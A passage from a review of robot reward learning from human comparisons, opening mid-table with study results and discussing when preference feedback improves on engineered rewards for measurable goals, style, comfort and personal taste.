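| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, return scaled from 0 (reference policy) to 1 | Exploits the reward | Unstable | Above 0 on all four tasks | 1 | Program | No |
| Ni and colleagues, final success on seven tasks | 53% | 59% | 99.0% | 99.3% | Vision-language model | UR5 arm |
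| Nayak and colleagues, runs that reached the goal | 67.5% | – | 77.5% | Same as base | People | Simulated |
| Palan and colleagues, users' preference | Five demonstrations | – | Preferred, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons | – | People | Fetch robot |
| Tian and colleagues, runs judged good on three tasks | 27% | – | 67% | – | People | Franka arm |
| Muslimani and colleagues, racing lap time | 276.0 s | – | 270.7 s | Same as base | Lap times | No |
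| Chen and colleagues, speed tracking | – | As good or better than engineered | – | Expert's ten terms | Language model | No |

Cao and colleagues' base-only figure is the final success rate on Door-unlock, and adding the residual raised success on that task to 100%. Their figure for the base and residual combined uses the full base reward. The policies run on the Franka and UR5 arms, in the first and third rows, were trained in simulation with labels from a program or a model.

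People's answers shaped what a physical robot did in only two studies, by Palan and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, and neither included a well-engineered reward. The studies that did include one mostly used labels from programs or models. Nayak and colleagues combined human judgements with an engineered reward, but in simulation. So none of the studies shows whether human feedback can improve a physical robot whose reward an engineer has already refined.

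CoRe's result rose from 53% to 99.0% with comparisons, but the benchmark's dense reward reached 99.3% without any. CoRe therefore saved engineering effort but did not produce better behaviour than the dense reward on that measure. That saving is useful when nobody has written a dense reward for a new task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tested a case where the written reward leads the policy to do the wrong thing. Their corrections changed the behaviour, not just the effort needed to achieve it, so this is better evidence that comparisons can add something to a written reward. However, they still judged behaviour by a formula that an engineer had already been able to write.

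### Measurable goals, style and taste

An engineer can measure the depth of a nail, the speed of a robot or the force on a patient's arm. For these goals, a formula is more accurate than a human judge, who also gets tired. Comparisons may still help to set their relative weights, as in Lunar Lander, but the engineer can also try several values.

Style is harder to measure, at least until someone finds the right quantity. Before researchers linked arm swing to angular momentum, an engineer could have seen that a stiff-armed walk looked wrong without knowing what to penalise. Comparisons let the robot learn from that impression immediately. The raters' confidence suggests that this would work best for humanoids, because a bad walk is easier to recognise than an unnatural arm movement. Raters were highly confident in all their naturalness ratings for the humanoids, but in only 60% of those for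 Meta-World's arms and 47% of those for the care robots.

Comfort depends on the person the robot touches. An engineer can limit how hard the robot scratches, but within the safe range one patient may want firm pressure and another a light touch. Someone judging a video can't feel the difference, so the patient has to make the comparison.

Personal taste is the best case for comparisons, because no single formula can suit everyone. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The disagreement may be noise from judging the same quality imperfectly, which a learner should average out, or it may reflect different tastes, in which case averaging would produce a robot that suited neither rater. Separate corrections for each user would avoid this, but each user would have to answer enough questions.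 A user could practically give twenty rankings, as in Tian and colleagues' RAPL, but not thousands of comparisons.

Engineering suitable features can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Muslimani and colleagues taught simulated cars to drive aggressively or timidly using 118 comparisons, labelled by signs such as collisions and leaving the track. Only two weights had to change. The aggressive reward had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and a collision penalty near zero, while the timid reward gave overtaking no weight and had a collision penalty of 2.4. The timid cars had fewer collisions than cars trained on the default reward but finished further back. A benchmark based only on finishing positions would count the timid cars as a failure, even though they drove as requested.
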